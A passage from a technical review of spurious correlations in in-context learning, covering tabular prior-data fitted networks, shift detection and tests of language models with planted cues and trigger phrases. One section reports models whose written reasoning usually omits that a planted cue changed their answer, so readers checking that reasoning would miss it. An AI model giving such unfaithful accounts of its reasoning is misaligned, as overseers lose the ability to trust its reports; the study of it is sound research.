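ERM and GroupDRO train from scratch on each context and keep updating while some examples are misclassified. Suppose ERM first learns a rule that uses only the background and gives a probability of 0.99 to the label that usually goes with it. With cross-entropy, each example's effect on the classifier's score is proportional to the gap between the true label and the predicted probability. The gap is 0.01 for each of the roughly 230 majority-group examples, or 2.3 in total, and 0.99 for each of the 26 minority-group examples, or about 26 in total. The minority-group examples therefore dominate the next updates and move the classifier towards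 other features.

With 768 coordinates and 256 examples, even a linear classifier can nearly always fit the whole context. It may do so partly by memorising the 26 exceptions, which is probably why ERM does not do better on new images. GroupDRO weights the exceptions more heavily, so they influence the classifier sooner and more strongly.

1-NN involves no fitting, but the added vector can harm it only up to a point. Once the vector is long enough that a query's nearest neighbour always shares the query's background, making the vector longer changes almost nothing.

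The transformer predicts in a single pass through six layers with fixed weights. Unless training has produced a step that checks whether the current rule labels the context examples correctly, the pass doesn't include one. A rule that worked on every grafted sequence can therefore mislabel all 26 exceptions without being corrected.

Naim and colleagues reduced error under shift with a hybrid model, in which a transformer turns the inputs into 16 features and ridge regression fits those features to the context labels. At σ = 10, the hybrid's error was 0.08, compared with 27.06 for the ordinary transformer, although its error without a shift was higher (0.0007 compared with 0.000009). The design may help less with spurious features because ridge regression, like ERM, minimises average error over the context. On Waterbirds-severe, the hybrid would probably share ERM's weakness unless the transformer's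 features already left out the background.

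## Do pretrained tabular models avoid spurious features in context?

Prior-data fitted networks such as TabPFN learn from far more in-context tasks than the transformers discussed so far, typically millions of synthetic tables. To make each table, a program draws a data-generating process θ from a distribution p(θ) that the designers have chosen, then uses it to generate both the labelled context rows and the query rows. Many of these processes are structural causal models, which compute each variable from its causes plus noise. The network trains to predict the queries' labels, and the prediction with the lowest expected loss is

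p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where x is the query and D the context. This averages the predictions of every possible process, with more weight on the processes that fit the context. The trained network approximates this average for a new table in a single pass.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) points out that the context and queries of a training table normally come from the same process, so training rewards the network for using any column that predicts the label in the context. Hidden confounders in the synthetic tables don't change this, because they affect context and queries alike. O'PRIOR, whose tables included spurious columns, is an exception.

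### A hidden confounder and the weight on a spurious column

*Entangled by Design* analyses this problem with a model of hospital data. A patient's measurements contain a health signal C and an artefact S from the hospital's equipment. A hidden variable U, such as demographics, influences both the artefact and the patient's recovery Y. With one column for each signal, the model is

S = β_S U + √(1 − β_S²) × noise + μ

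Y = β_C C + β_Y U + noise,

where μ is an offset that differs between hospitals. The predictor sees C, αS and some columns of pure noise, and α sets how strongly the artefact appears in the data. Changing S would not change Y, but within a hospital the two have a covariance of ρ_S = β_S β_Y, because both depend on U. The covariance of C and Y is ρ_C = β_C.

Suppose the context comes from one hospital and the predictor is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With unlimited context, it minimises

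E[(Y − w_C C − w_S αS)²] + λ(w_C² + w_S²)

after centring the variables. C and S are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so apart from a constant this splits into two separate problems:

(1 + λ)w_C² − 2ρ_C w_C  and  (α² + λ)w_S² − 2αρ_S w_S.

Setting each derivative to zero gives

w_C = ρ_C / (1 + λ)  and  w_S = αρ_S / (α² + λ).

The weight on the artefact is zero only if ρ_S is zero. A larger penalty shrinks both this weight and the weight on health. For example, if ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3 and α = 1, the weights on S and C are 0.7 and 0.3 without a penalty, and 0.23 and 0.10 with λ = 2. The artefact's weight is 2.3 times the health signal's in both cases. More context doesn't help either, because the estimated weights converge to these values. The proof covers only ridge regression, but it illustrates the earlier point that one environment is not enough to identify the core feature.

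To compare ridge regression with TabPFN, which has no such weights, the researchers defined a causal sensitivity ratio. They replace the query's S with a value from another hospital and record how far the prediction moves, then do the same with C. The ratio is the average absolute movement for S divided by the average for C. A model that ignores the artefact scores 0. For ridge regression, the ratio is

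[α² / (α² + λ)] × (ρ_S / ρ_C) × (1 + λ)κ,

where κ is the average size of the change in S divided by the average size of the change in C. In the experiments κ was about 1.52, because swapping S also changed the hospital's offset. A model with equal weights on the two signals would therefore score 1.52 rather than 1.

The ratio works only if C and S are in separate columns. If a single column held C + αS, the model would have one weight for both, which would cancel out of the ratio. The paper's main results therefore concern something close to an ordinary spurious column, although it presents S as a hidden part of a measurement.

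### TabPFN compared with ridge regression

The researchers ran both methods on simulated tables with three health columns, three artefact columns and four noise columns. Across 16 combinations of ρ_S and ρ_C, with α = 1, the sensitivity ratio correlated with ρ_S/ρ_C at 0.997 for ridge regression and 0.979 for TabPFN. So TabPFN's reliance on the artefact followed the same pattern as ridge regression's, although the formula doesn't apply directly to TabPFN.

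The effect of more context depended on which signal was stronger. The table gives the ratio for ridge regression.

| Context rows | Artefact stronger (ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3) | Equal (0.5, 0.5) | Health stronger (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.09 |
| 64 | 3.27 | 1.69 | 0.79 |
| 128 | 3.66 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 512 | 3.48 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Formula, unlimited context | 3.54 | 1.52 | 0.65 |

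With 16 rows, the estimated weights are mostly noise of about the same size for both signals, so the ratios start fairly close to 1.52. More rows move the ratios towards the values in the formula. TabPFN's ratio changed in the same directions, from 3.14 to 4.95 when ρ_S was 0.7 and from 0.86 to 0.60 when ρ_S was 0.3. More context therefore increases reliance on a spurious column when it is the stronger predictor, and reduces that reliance when the core column is stronger.

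The researchers also varied α, which gave 64 settings in all. TabPFN had a higher ratio than ridge regression in only 15 of them, and the median difference across all settings slightly favoured TabPFN. In most of the 15, the artefact was both strongly predictive and prominent in the data. In one such setting, with ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3 and α = 1, TabPFN's ratio was 5.78 and ridge regression's was 3.56. The paper concludes that more expressive models are more vulnerable in such settings, but it compared only two models, which differ in much more than expressiveness.

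### Irrelevant columns are a different problem

Several studies report that TabPFN copes well with useless columns, which can sound like evidence that it avoids spurious ones. The difference lies in what the context shows:

| Kind of column | Predicts the label in the context? | Predicts it for the query? |
|---|---|---|
| Core | yes | yes |
| Redundant, such as a transformed copy of a core column | yes | yes |
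| Irrelevant | no, apart from chance | no |
| Spurious | yes | no, or in a different way |

A learner can identify an irrelevant column from the context alone by checking its correlation with the label. In a table of 1,500 rows, a random column typically has a correlation of about 0.03 with the label, and the largest of 500 such correlations will usually be below 0.1. A spurious column can have a correlation of 0.7, so a learner that discards only weakly correlated columns would keep it.

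Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN synthetic tables with 1,500 rows and two informative columns. TabPFN's AUC stayed high as they added random columns, increasing the total from 4 to 512. It also stayed high when up to 128 of the 512 columns were non-linear transformations of the informative ones. Those columns are redundant rather than spurious, because their relation to the label also held in the test data. In both experiments, TabPFN could safely rely on every column that predicted the label in the context.

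Not every tabular model handles irrelevant columns this well. In *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added seven irrelevant columns for every original one in 42 real regression datasets. The median drop in R², the share of variance the predictions explain, was 0.0014 for TabPFN v2 and 0.0713 for TabDPT. TabDPT turns each row into one token, whereas TabPFN v2 keeps columns separate and alternates between attention across rows and across columns.

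The two models also had different training data, so Zhao and colleagues trained small versions of both architectures on the same linear tasks. When only one of ten columns affected the outcome, the version that kept columns apart came much closer to the best possible predictor. When all ten did, the two were nearly equal. The reason lies in the best estimate of column j's coefficient, which is

λ × qⱼ × cⱼ.

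Here λ is a constant that shrinks all the estimates, cⱼ is the average of xⱼy over the context, and qⱼ is the probability, given the context, that column j has any effect. If every column has an effect, all the qⱼ are 1 and the model can treat the columns alike. Otherwise it has to compute a separate qⱼ for each column, which is easier if the architecture keeps the columns separate.

This skill can make a spurious column more harmful, because qⱼ depends on the association in the context. If exactly one column has an effect, the odds that it is column 1 rather than column 2 are

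exp[ n²v²(c₁² − c₂²) / (2σ²(nv² + σ²)) ],

where n is the number of context rows, v² the variance of the active coefficient and σ² the noise variance. Take v² = 1 and σ² = 2.25, as in the experiments, and suppose a spurious column has c₁ = 0.8 and a core column has c₂ = 0.6. The odds in favour of the spurious column are about 20 to 1 with 50 rows and 440 to 1 with 100. Ridge regression would keep the two weights in proportion, at 0.8 to 0.6, while the sparse predictor almost drops the core column. If TabPFN's training tables favoured rules with few active columns, this could explain why it relied on the artefact more than ridge regression did when the artefact was strong, and less when it was weak. Nobody has tested this.

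Irrelevant columns can also cause errors by changing between context and query. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) studied six datasets that record the share of each microbial species in people's guts, with a disease or obesity as the label. They left the context unchanged and altered the queries by removing abundant species, replacing low values with zeros, or replacing zeros with values observed in other samples. They exempted the most informative species from these changes.

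Filling in zeros reduced performance the most, by up to 32 points of AUC for TabDPT, and every statistically significant change in any model was a loss. Random forests and XGBoost, two conventional decision-tree methods, were affected much less than most of the pretrained models, of which TabPFN was affected least. Adding zeros lowered the accuracy of most models but improved TabDPT's by up to 20 points. Perciballi and colleagues conclude that the models depend on the overall structure of a row as well as on its informative columns.

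However, the alterations also changed the protected columns, because the researchers rescaled every row afterward to make its shares sum to 1. If filling in zeros doubles a row's total, a protected species with a share of 2% ends up with 1%. The alterations therefore weakened the useful signal too, and the benchmark doesn't separate this from the effect of altering the other columns. The benchmark provides evidence that context-to-query shift harms these models, but not that they relied on spurious correlations.

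### Columns and backgrounds that stop predicting

In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) ran a more direct test by adding a spurious column to four real datasets. The column averaged 0 for class 0 in both the context and the test data, but for class 1 its average changed from 1 in the context to −1 in the test data. The table gives accuracy, with contexts of 500 rows for the original Law and Adult data.

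| Dataset | TabPFN, original data | TabPFN, reversed column | Random forest, reversed column | Logistic regression, reversed column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (heart disease) | 96% | 87% | 68% | 49% |
| Bank (bank customers) | 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| Adult (income) | 86% | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Law (law students) | 90% | 21% | 56% | 19% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that TabPFN is robust to spurious correlations and treat Law as an anomaly caused by its very unbalanced classes. The Adult results are also weaker than they look. About three quarters of the people in Adult have the lower income, usually class 0, and the column did not change for class 0. A model could therefore score about 76% while getting every high earner wrong, and TabPFN scored 75%.

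TabPFN did well on the two datasets where the original columns already predicted the label almost perfectly. This matches the favourable version of the two-feature example, where the best predictor did not need the spurious feature. Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, but the results don't suggest that training on causal models taught TabPFN to recognise a spurious column.

Results on Waterbirds were similar. Nguyen and colleagues gave TabPFN a context of 1,024 DINOv2 embeddings from the majority groups only, so the context contained no evidence that the background was spurious. TabPFN was 98.8% accurate on new images from the majority groups and 87.1% accurate on images from the minority groups. Minority-group accuracy was probably fairly high because the background is weakly represented in these embeddings, which also helped 1-NN.

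Nguyen and colleagues also tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN, whose training tables come from causal models that change gradually over time. Its accuracy on the minority groups was lower, at 82.3%. Across all the datasets they tried, it averaged 1.4 points lower accuracy on shifted data than ordinary TabPFN. Training with one kind of shift therefore did not prepare the network for others, much as training on a narrow range of regression tasks did not prepare transformers for tasks outside that range.

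### Changing the context instead of the model

Since users of TabPFN rarely retrain it, *Entangled by Design* proposes two changes to the context, both of which require knowing which environment each row came from. The first is to mix environments by taking equal numbers of context rows from each. Similar patients from hospitals with different offsets then have different artefact values, which weakens the link between artefact and outcome.

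The second, S-swap, also requires an estimate of which columns hold the artefact. For each context row, it adds a copy with the same health columns and label, but with the artefact columns of a row from another hospital. For example, a patient with health 2, artefact 5 and outcome 7 gets a copy with health 2, artefact −1 and outcome 7. In the added rows, the artefact has no relation to the outcome.

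The table shows the results for ρ_S = 0.7, ρ_C = 0.3 and α = 1. Error is the root mean squared error in new environments.

| Context | Ridge: ratio | Ridge: error | TabPFN: ratio | TabPFN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.56 | 5.15 | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| Mixed environments | 1.27 | 3.45 | 2.17 | 3.18 |
| S-swap | 0.93 | 3.39 | 0.07 | 3.54 |

For ridge regression, both changes reduced the error by about a third. For TabPFN, S-swap removed nearly all reliance on the artefact but slightly increased the error. Mixing environments removed less reliance but lowered the error by 9%. It also gave TabPFN a lower error than S-swap in all five settings the researchers tried.

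It is unclear how much of the gain from mixing depends on taking equal numbers of rows from each environment. The paper describes the standard context as 64 rows drawn at random from all the training environments, which would already be almost as mixed as a balanced context. However, the standard ratios are identical to those it reports for its default set-up of 300 rows from a single environment. If the standard context also came from a single environment, the comparison shows the benefit of using several environments instead of one.

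### Lower reliance without lower error

The sensitivity ratio can fall because a model reacts less to the artefact or because it reacts more to health. With S-swap, TabPFN did both. Its average reaction to a change in the artefact fell from 1.89 to 0.05, and its reaction to a change in health rose from 0.14 to 1.35. With the coefficients in the paper's main equations, the correct reaction to health would be about 0.65, so TabPFN seems to have gone from reacting too little to reacting about twice as much as it should. The added rows may have caused this, because each twin repeats the original label exactly, including the part that came from U and from noise. This makes health appear to determine the outcome more precisely than it does.

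Ignoring the artefact may not even be the best policy in this model. The paper says that the link between artefact and outcome breaks down at a new hospital, but its equations change only the artefact's average. Within the new hospital, S still carries information about U, and U still affects the outcome. Suppose the new hospital's offset differs by δ from that of the context. Compared with ignoring S, a weight of w on it (with α = 1) changes the mean squared error by

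w²(1 + δ²) − 2wρ_S.

For ρ_S = 0.7, this gives:

| Weight on the artefact | Change in squared error, δ = 0.5 | Change in squared error, δ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 0.70 (ridge with a negligible penalty) | −0.37 | +0.61 |

Relying fully on the artefact is harmful only if the offset changes by more than 1, and giving it a small weight is better than giving it none in both columns. This may be one reason mixing environments, which reduces the weight without removing it, gave TabPFN the lowest error.

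Error can also fall while reliance on spurious features rises. In another test with ridge regression, the researchers added copies of the context rows that contained only the health signal and the label. The error fell from 5.15 to 3.80, but the sensitivity ratio rose from 3.56 to 4.00.

The researchers then tried both methods on 16,382 human pancreas cells, which different laboratories had measured with five sequencing technologies. The technologies served as environments, and the outcome was the activity of the insulin gene. To estimate the artefact columns, they summarised the gene data in fewer components and picked the five that varied more between technologies than between cell types. They made the problem harder by adding half of one of these five components to the outcome.

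| Context | Sensitivity ratio | Error on new technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.42 | 1.74 |
| Mixed environments | 3.40 | 1.64 |
| S-swap | 0.38 | 9.12 |

The paper attributes the fivefold increase in error to the swapped rows, which combine components in ways that no real technology produces. The test's design probably also contributes, because the formula for the outcome includes the added component for every cell, including those from the new technologies. A model that ignores the component will therefore make larger errors even if it does everything else right. The experiment shows that S-swap can reduce reliance on columns that it has to estimate from data, but it's a poor test of whether doing so improves predictions.

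### Detecting a harmful shift

Nguyen and colleagues developed a test, called CALD, for whether a model's predictions on new data have become unreliable. It can help even when nobody knows which columns are spurious, and it needs no labels for the new data. CALD uses a small set of labelled examples from the same source as the context, called the anchor. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its predictions on the new data while still predicting the anchor's labels correctly.

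If the new data resemble the anchor, these aims conflict, and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the new data are different, the network can change its predictions on them without disturbing those on the anchor, and the loss falls. The researchers repeat the procedure on 50 batches from the familiar source, then raise an alarm if the anchor loss for a new batch falls within the lowest 5% of those results. If all settings are fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm on unshifted data is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee doesn't cover the main experiments, because the researchers chose the learning rate partly with data known to be shifted, though a fixed rate gave similar average results.

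On Waterbirds, where the familiar batches came from the majority groups and the new ones from the minority groups, CALD raised an alarm for 99% of the new batches with TabICL, another prior-data fitted network, but for only 46% with TabPFN. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that they retrained too small a part of TabPFN. On this dataset, simply checking whether the network had become less confident caught all the new batches.

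It is harder to avoid false alarms when a shift does no damage. Across seven datasets with little or no loss of accuracy, CALD raised fewer false alarms than most of the simpler tests, but it still raised them frequently on several of the datasets. On one dataset of hospital readmissions, TabPFN was 2.3 points more accurate on the new data, yet CALD raised an alarm for over 90% of the batches. The test responds to changes in the inputs, including changes that don't affect the model's mistakes.

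For the same reason, CALD can detect that a spurious feature has stopped predicting the label only if the inputs look different as a result. The inputs do look different on Waterbirds, because birds appear against unfamiliar backgrounds. If a hospital changed its definition of recovery while its patients and equipment stayed the same, the inputs would not change, and no test could detect the change in definition without new labels.

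## Do language models avoid spurious features in their prompts?

Language models also learn in context, but they are trained mainly to predict the next word of ordinary text. Unlike the sequences in the earlier experiments, this text isn't arranged so that a feature predicts the labels of some examples and then fails on a query. This training also teaches them a lot about the world. A transformer that receives permuted embeddings has no advance information about which coordinates describe a bird, while a language model that classifies film reviews has already learned that the opinion matters more than the punctuation. Harutyunyan and colleagues hope their work will lead to language models that resist spurious correlations in prompts, but they did not test any language models.

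A language model could avoid a spurious feature by using prior knowledge that the feature is irrelevant or by inferring this from the examples. If two features both match every label, only prior knowledge can decide between them. An experiment therefore tests inference only if the features disagree in some of the examples.

### Prompts that fit two rules

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Their basic prompt contained 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, all the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the model on 1,200 texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often it followed each feature.

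Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, davinci and text-davinci-002, strongly preferred sentiment to other features of a review, such as its length, its final punctuation mark or the word "food". This preference came from prior knowledge, but the models did not always prefer the feature that a task normally depends on. In MultiNLI, where the usual task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, davinci followed the genre of the text on 88% to 89% of the queries. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, did so on only 29% to 40%.

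Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less common feature, such as length instead of sentiment. The table shows how often the models followed that feature, averaged over tasks.

| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that describe the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
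| Features disagree in half of the examples | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Only the last row tests inference from the examples alone. In those prompts, the intended feature matched all 16 labels and the usual feature matched only eight. A learner that checked both features against the labels would have followed the intended one on every query, but text-davinci-002 did so on only about half.

The clearest case is the negation feature in MultiNLI, which is similar to the spurious feature in the earlier experiments. Text-davinci-002 followed negation words on 34.7% of queries with the basic prompt and 35.4% when half of the examples separated negation from the usual feature. An instruction raised this to 63.4%, so the model could use negation when told to but hardly learned to do so from the examples.

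Larger models may be better at this. Si and colleagues cite research in which the ability to learn labels that contradict prior knowledge emerged as models got larger. But a model that learns more readily from its examples might also pick up more of their accidental patterns.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted a spurious feature in prompts with four examples. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to every example of one class, and then to test texts from the other classes. The trigger and the content predicted the labels equally well in the prompt, so a model could resist the trigger only by using prior knowledge that it was irrelevant.

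On one set of film reviews, the trigger sentence lowered the accuracy of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, from 96.0% to 62.3%. When the test texts lacked the trigger, accuracy changed by only a few points, so the trigger did not make the examples much less useful. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in just one of them caused a large drop.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. Averaged over four classification datasets, the trigger word lowered accuracy by 8.8 points for the smallest OPT model and 18.9 for the largest, while the sentence lowered it by 29.6 and 32.9. When the task was to extract a film director's name, the largest model lost less accuracy than the smallest.

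Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with images. In the examples, all images of one category came from one domain, such as photographs, and all images of the other category came from a second domain, such as drawings. The queries reversed this pairing, so a model that used only the domain would get every query wrong. The table gives accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini.

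| Images | GPT-4V, no examples | GPT-4V, 8 examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (CMNIST) | 89.6% | 80.3% | 46.9% | 58.3% |
| Objects in several styles (DomainNet) | 85.0% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 86.0% |
| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 80.0% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 50.0% | 47.0% | 51.0% | 54.1% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 49.0% | 51.0% | 58.7% | 64.6% |

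The misleading examples raised accuracy in seven of Zhang and colleagues' ten comparisons, so the models did not rely mainly on the domain. They still describe spurious correlations as a substantial threat to in-context learning. Fewer examples could do more harm, and GPT-4V's accuracy on the coloured digits fell to 49.0% with only two.

The skin lesions are the most informative case, because the models knew little about them and had to learn from the examples. Eight examples from the queries' own distribution raised accuracy by 20 points for GPT-4V and 18 for Gemini. Examples from another domain, without the reversed correlation, added 14 and 18 points. With the reversed correlation, the gains were only 2 and 6. The comparison is rough because these were separate experiments with different starting accuracies, but it suggests that a spurious correlation reduces accuracy more when the model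 has little prior knowledge of the task.

The choice of examples also matters when no correlation has been planted in them. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts* that one random example from another domain lowered Gemini's accuracy on skin lesions by 4.2 points.

### Tests on newer models

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a spurious cue in the examples given to ten newer models. Each prompt began with several easy multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct answer. The final question, from the general-knowledge test MMLU, had a square next to an option that might be wrong. The table shows how often models switched to the marked option when they would otherwise have chosen another. The last column shows how often a neutral phrase in the prompt changed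 an answer.

| Model | Black square | White square | Neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 12.9% | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.6% | 14.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 22.0% | 1.3% |

The models usually answered correctly without a cue, so most switches were to wrong answers. However, the square had marked the right answer in every example, so a model could reasonably treat it as an answer key. As in the two-feature case, the examples did not show whether the square would stay reliable. In one case, Gemini's written reasoning favoured option A, but it chose the marked option because it treated the square as part of the format the user wanted.

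The models' written reasoning often left out the cue's influence. When the black square changed an answer, DeepSeek R1's reasoning mentioned this effect in 25% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 3%. Someone reading the reasoning to check for spurious features would therefore have missed most cases.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on the frontier models of late 2026. The models that Chua and Evans tested are nearly two years old, and current systems may switch at very different rates.

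### Explanations in the examples

Adding explanations to the examples might help a model use the right feature. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) compared three kinds of prompt, each with eight examples. The first gave only the labels, and the second also explained why each label was correct. The third, the paper's own method, gave an argument for every possible label before stating the correct one, then asked the model to do the same for the query and choose the label with the most valid argument. GPT-4o wrote all the explanations in the examples.

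They tested five models on datasets designed to defeat superficial strategies. HANS, for instance, contains pairs of sentences that share many words, though one may not follow from the other. The sentence pairs in PAWS also share many words but may not be paraphrases. The in-context examples came from SNLI and QQP, which are ordinary datasets for the same two tasks.

| Model and prompt | HANS | PAWS | SNLI | QQP |
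|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, labels only | 88.1% | 65.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o, one explanation | 86.4% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o, all labels explained | 88.9% | 70.9% | 90.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, labels only | 73.1% | 58.1% | 87.2% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one explanation | 78.3% | 56.3% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, all labels explained | 85.4% | 66.4% | 84.0% | 81.6% |

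For each of the five models, explaining every label gave the best results on at least six of the eight shifted datasets, but it often lowered accuracy on the ordinary datasets, where imitating the examples works well. Asking GPT-4o to consider each label, without explanations in the examples, helped less. The model often gave a general chain of reasoning instead of an argument for each label.

Honda and Oka did not plant a spurious cue in their examples, and nothing in them showed that word overlap was unreliable. The models therefore probably improved by using their existing knowledge of language more carefully, and the experiment does not test whether explanations help a model infer which feature to avoid. Si and colleagues did use explanations to steer models towards a chosen feature, but they named the feature in those explanations.

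### Training models to ignore cues

Developers can also change a model's prior knowledge by training it to ignore cues. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods that train a model to answer the same way with and without a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B", using two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four methods made the models follow wrong cues of this type less often. The effect was weaker on five types of cue that were absent from training, including wrongly labelled examples and misleading squares.

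The models also followed correct cues less often. Gupta and colleagues would have called a method selective if it reduced how often models followed correct cues by at most half as much as it did for wrong cues. In every case, the reduction was larger for correct cues, usually by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. Ignoring the cue minimises the training loss in all four methods, and about 80% of the training cues were wrong. The transformer trained only on Waterbirds similarly learned to discount the background even when the background was the label.

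What the models learned also depended on where the cue appeared. In training, the cue always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong cues by less than a tenth. Training with cues in several positions helped one method handle cues at the end, but did not make it more selective.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses a form of training closer to balanced queries. It trains Qwen3-4B, another small model, by reinforcement learning with cues that are equally likely to support right and wrong answers. Training only on claims about what most people think also made the model more robust to appeals to authority and to distractions, which suggests that robustness can extend to new kinds of cue. The model still performed well when the cue was correct. However, the cues were statements in the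 prompt instead of patterns across labelled examples, so the training did not require the model to infer anything from examples.

### Training on many spurious patterns

The closest parallel to training on many tasks with shifted queries comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns, such as an umbrella that leads a model to say it is raining when the sun is visible. They started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, and GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out the errors that seemed to come from a spurious feature. For each of these errors, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the pattern if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

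The researchers tested 15 models without any examples in the prompt, so the benchmark measures only what the models learned beforehand. On the original images, the best models scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. These scores exaggerate the problem because the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models may make similar mistakes. On the generated images with the spurious feature, the best model, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions. A prompt that warned of spurious features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9%.

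Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on about 70% of the patterns and tested them on unseen patterns. The table gives the models' accuracy on the original images for those patterns and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B: unseen patterns | Ordinary | Qwen 2.5 7B: unseen patterns | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
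| Original images | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on some spurious patterns helped the models with others. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that their accuracy on ordinary questions fell because they had relied on shortcuts to answer them.

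Alternatively, the models may have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which was wrong throughout the spurious training data. If every question had either two or four options, a 40.7% chance of guessing correctly would mean that about 63% had two. A model that always rejected the obvious answer and guessed among the rest would then score about 75%, close to the 78% to 80% in the table. It would also do badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The fine-tuned models still got most ordinary questions right, so they cannot always have followed this rule, but it could explain part of both the gain and the loss.

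The results also do not isolate the effect of diversity. The original and generated images covered the same patterns, but there were ten times as many generated images, so the larger gain came from more or different images rather than from more patterns. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced some of the patterns with ordinary questions and found that accuracy on unseen patterns rose with the number of patterns in training. But the share of training questions with a misleading feature rose too. They could have separated the two effects by spreading a fixed number of misleading images over 10, 40 or 80 patterns.
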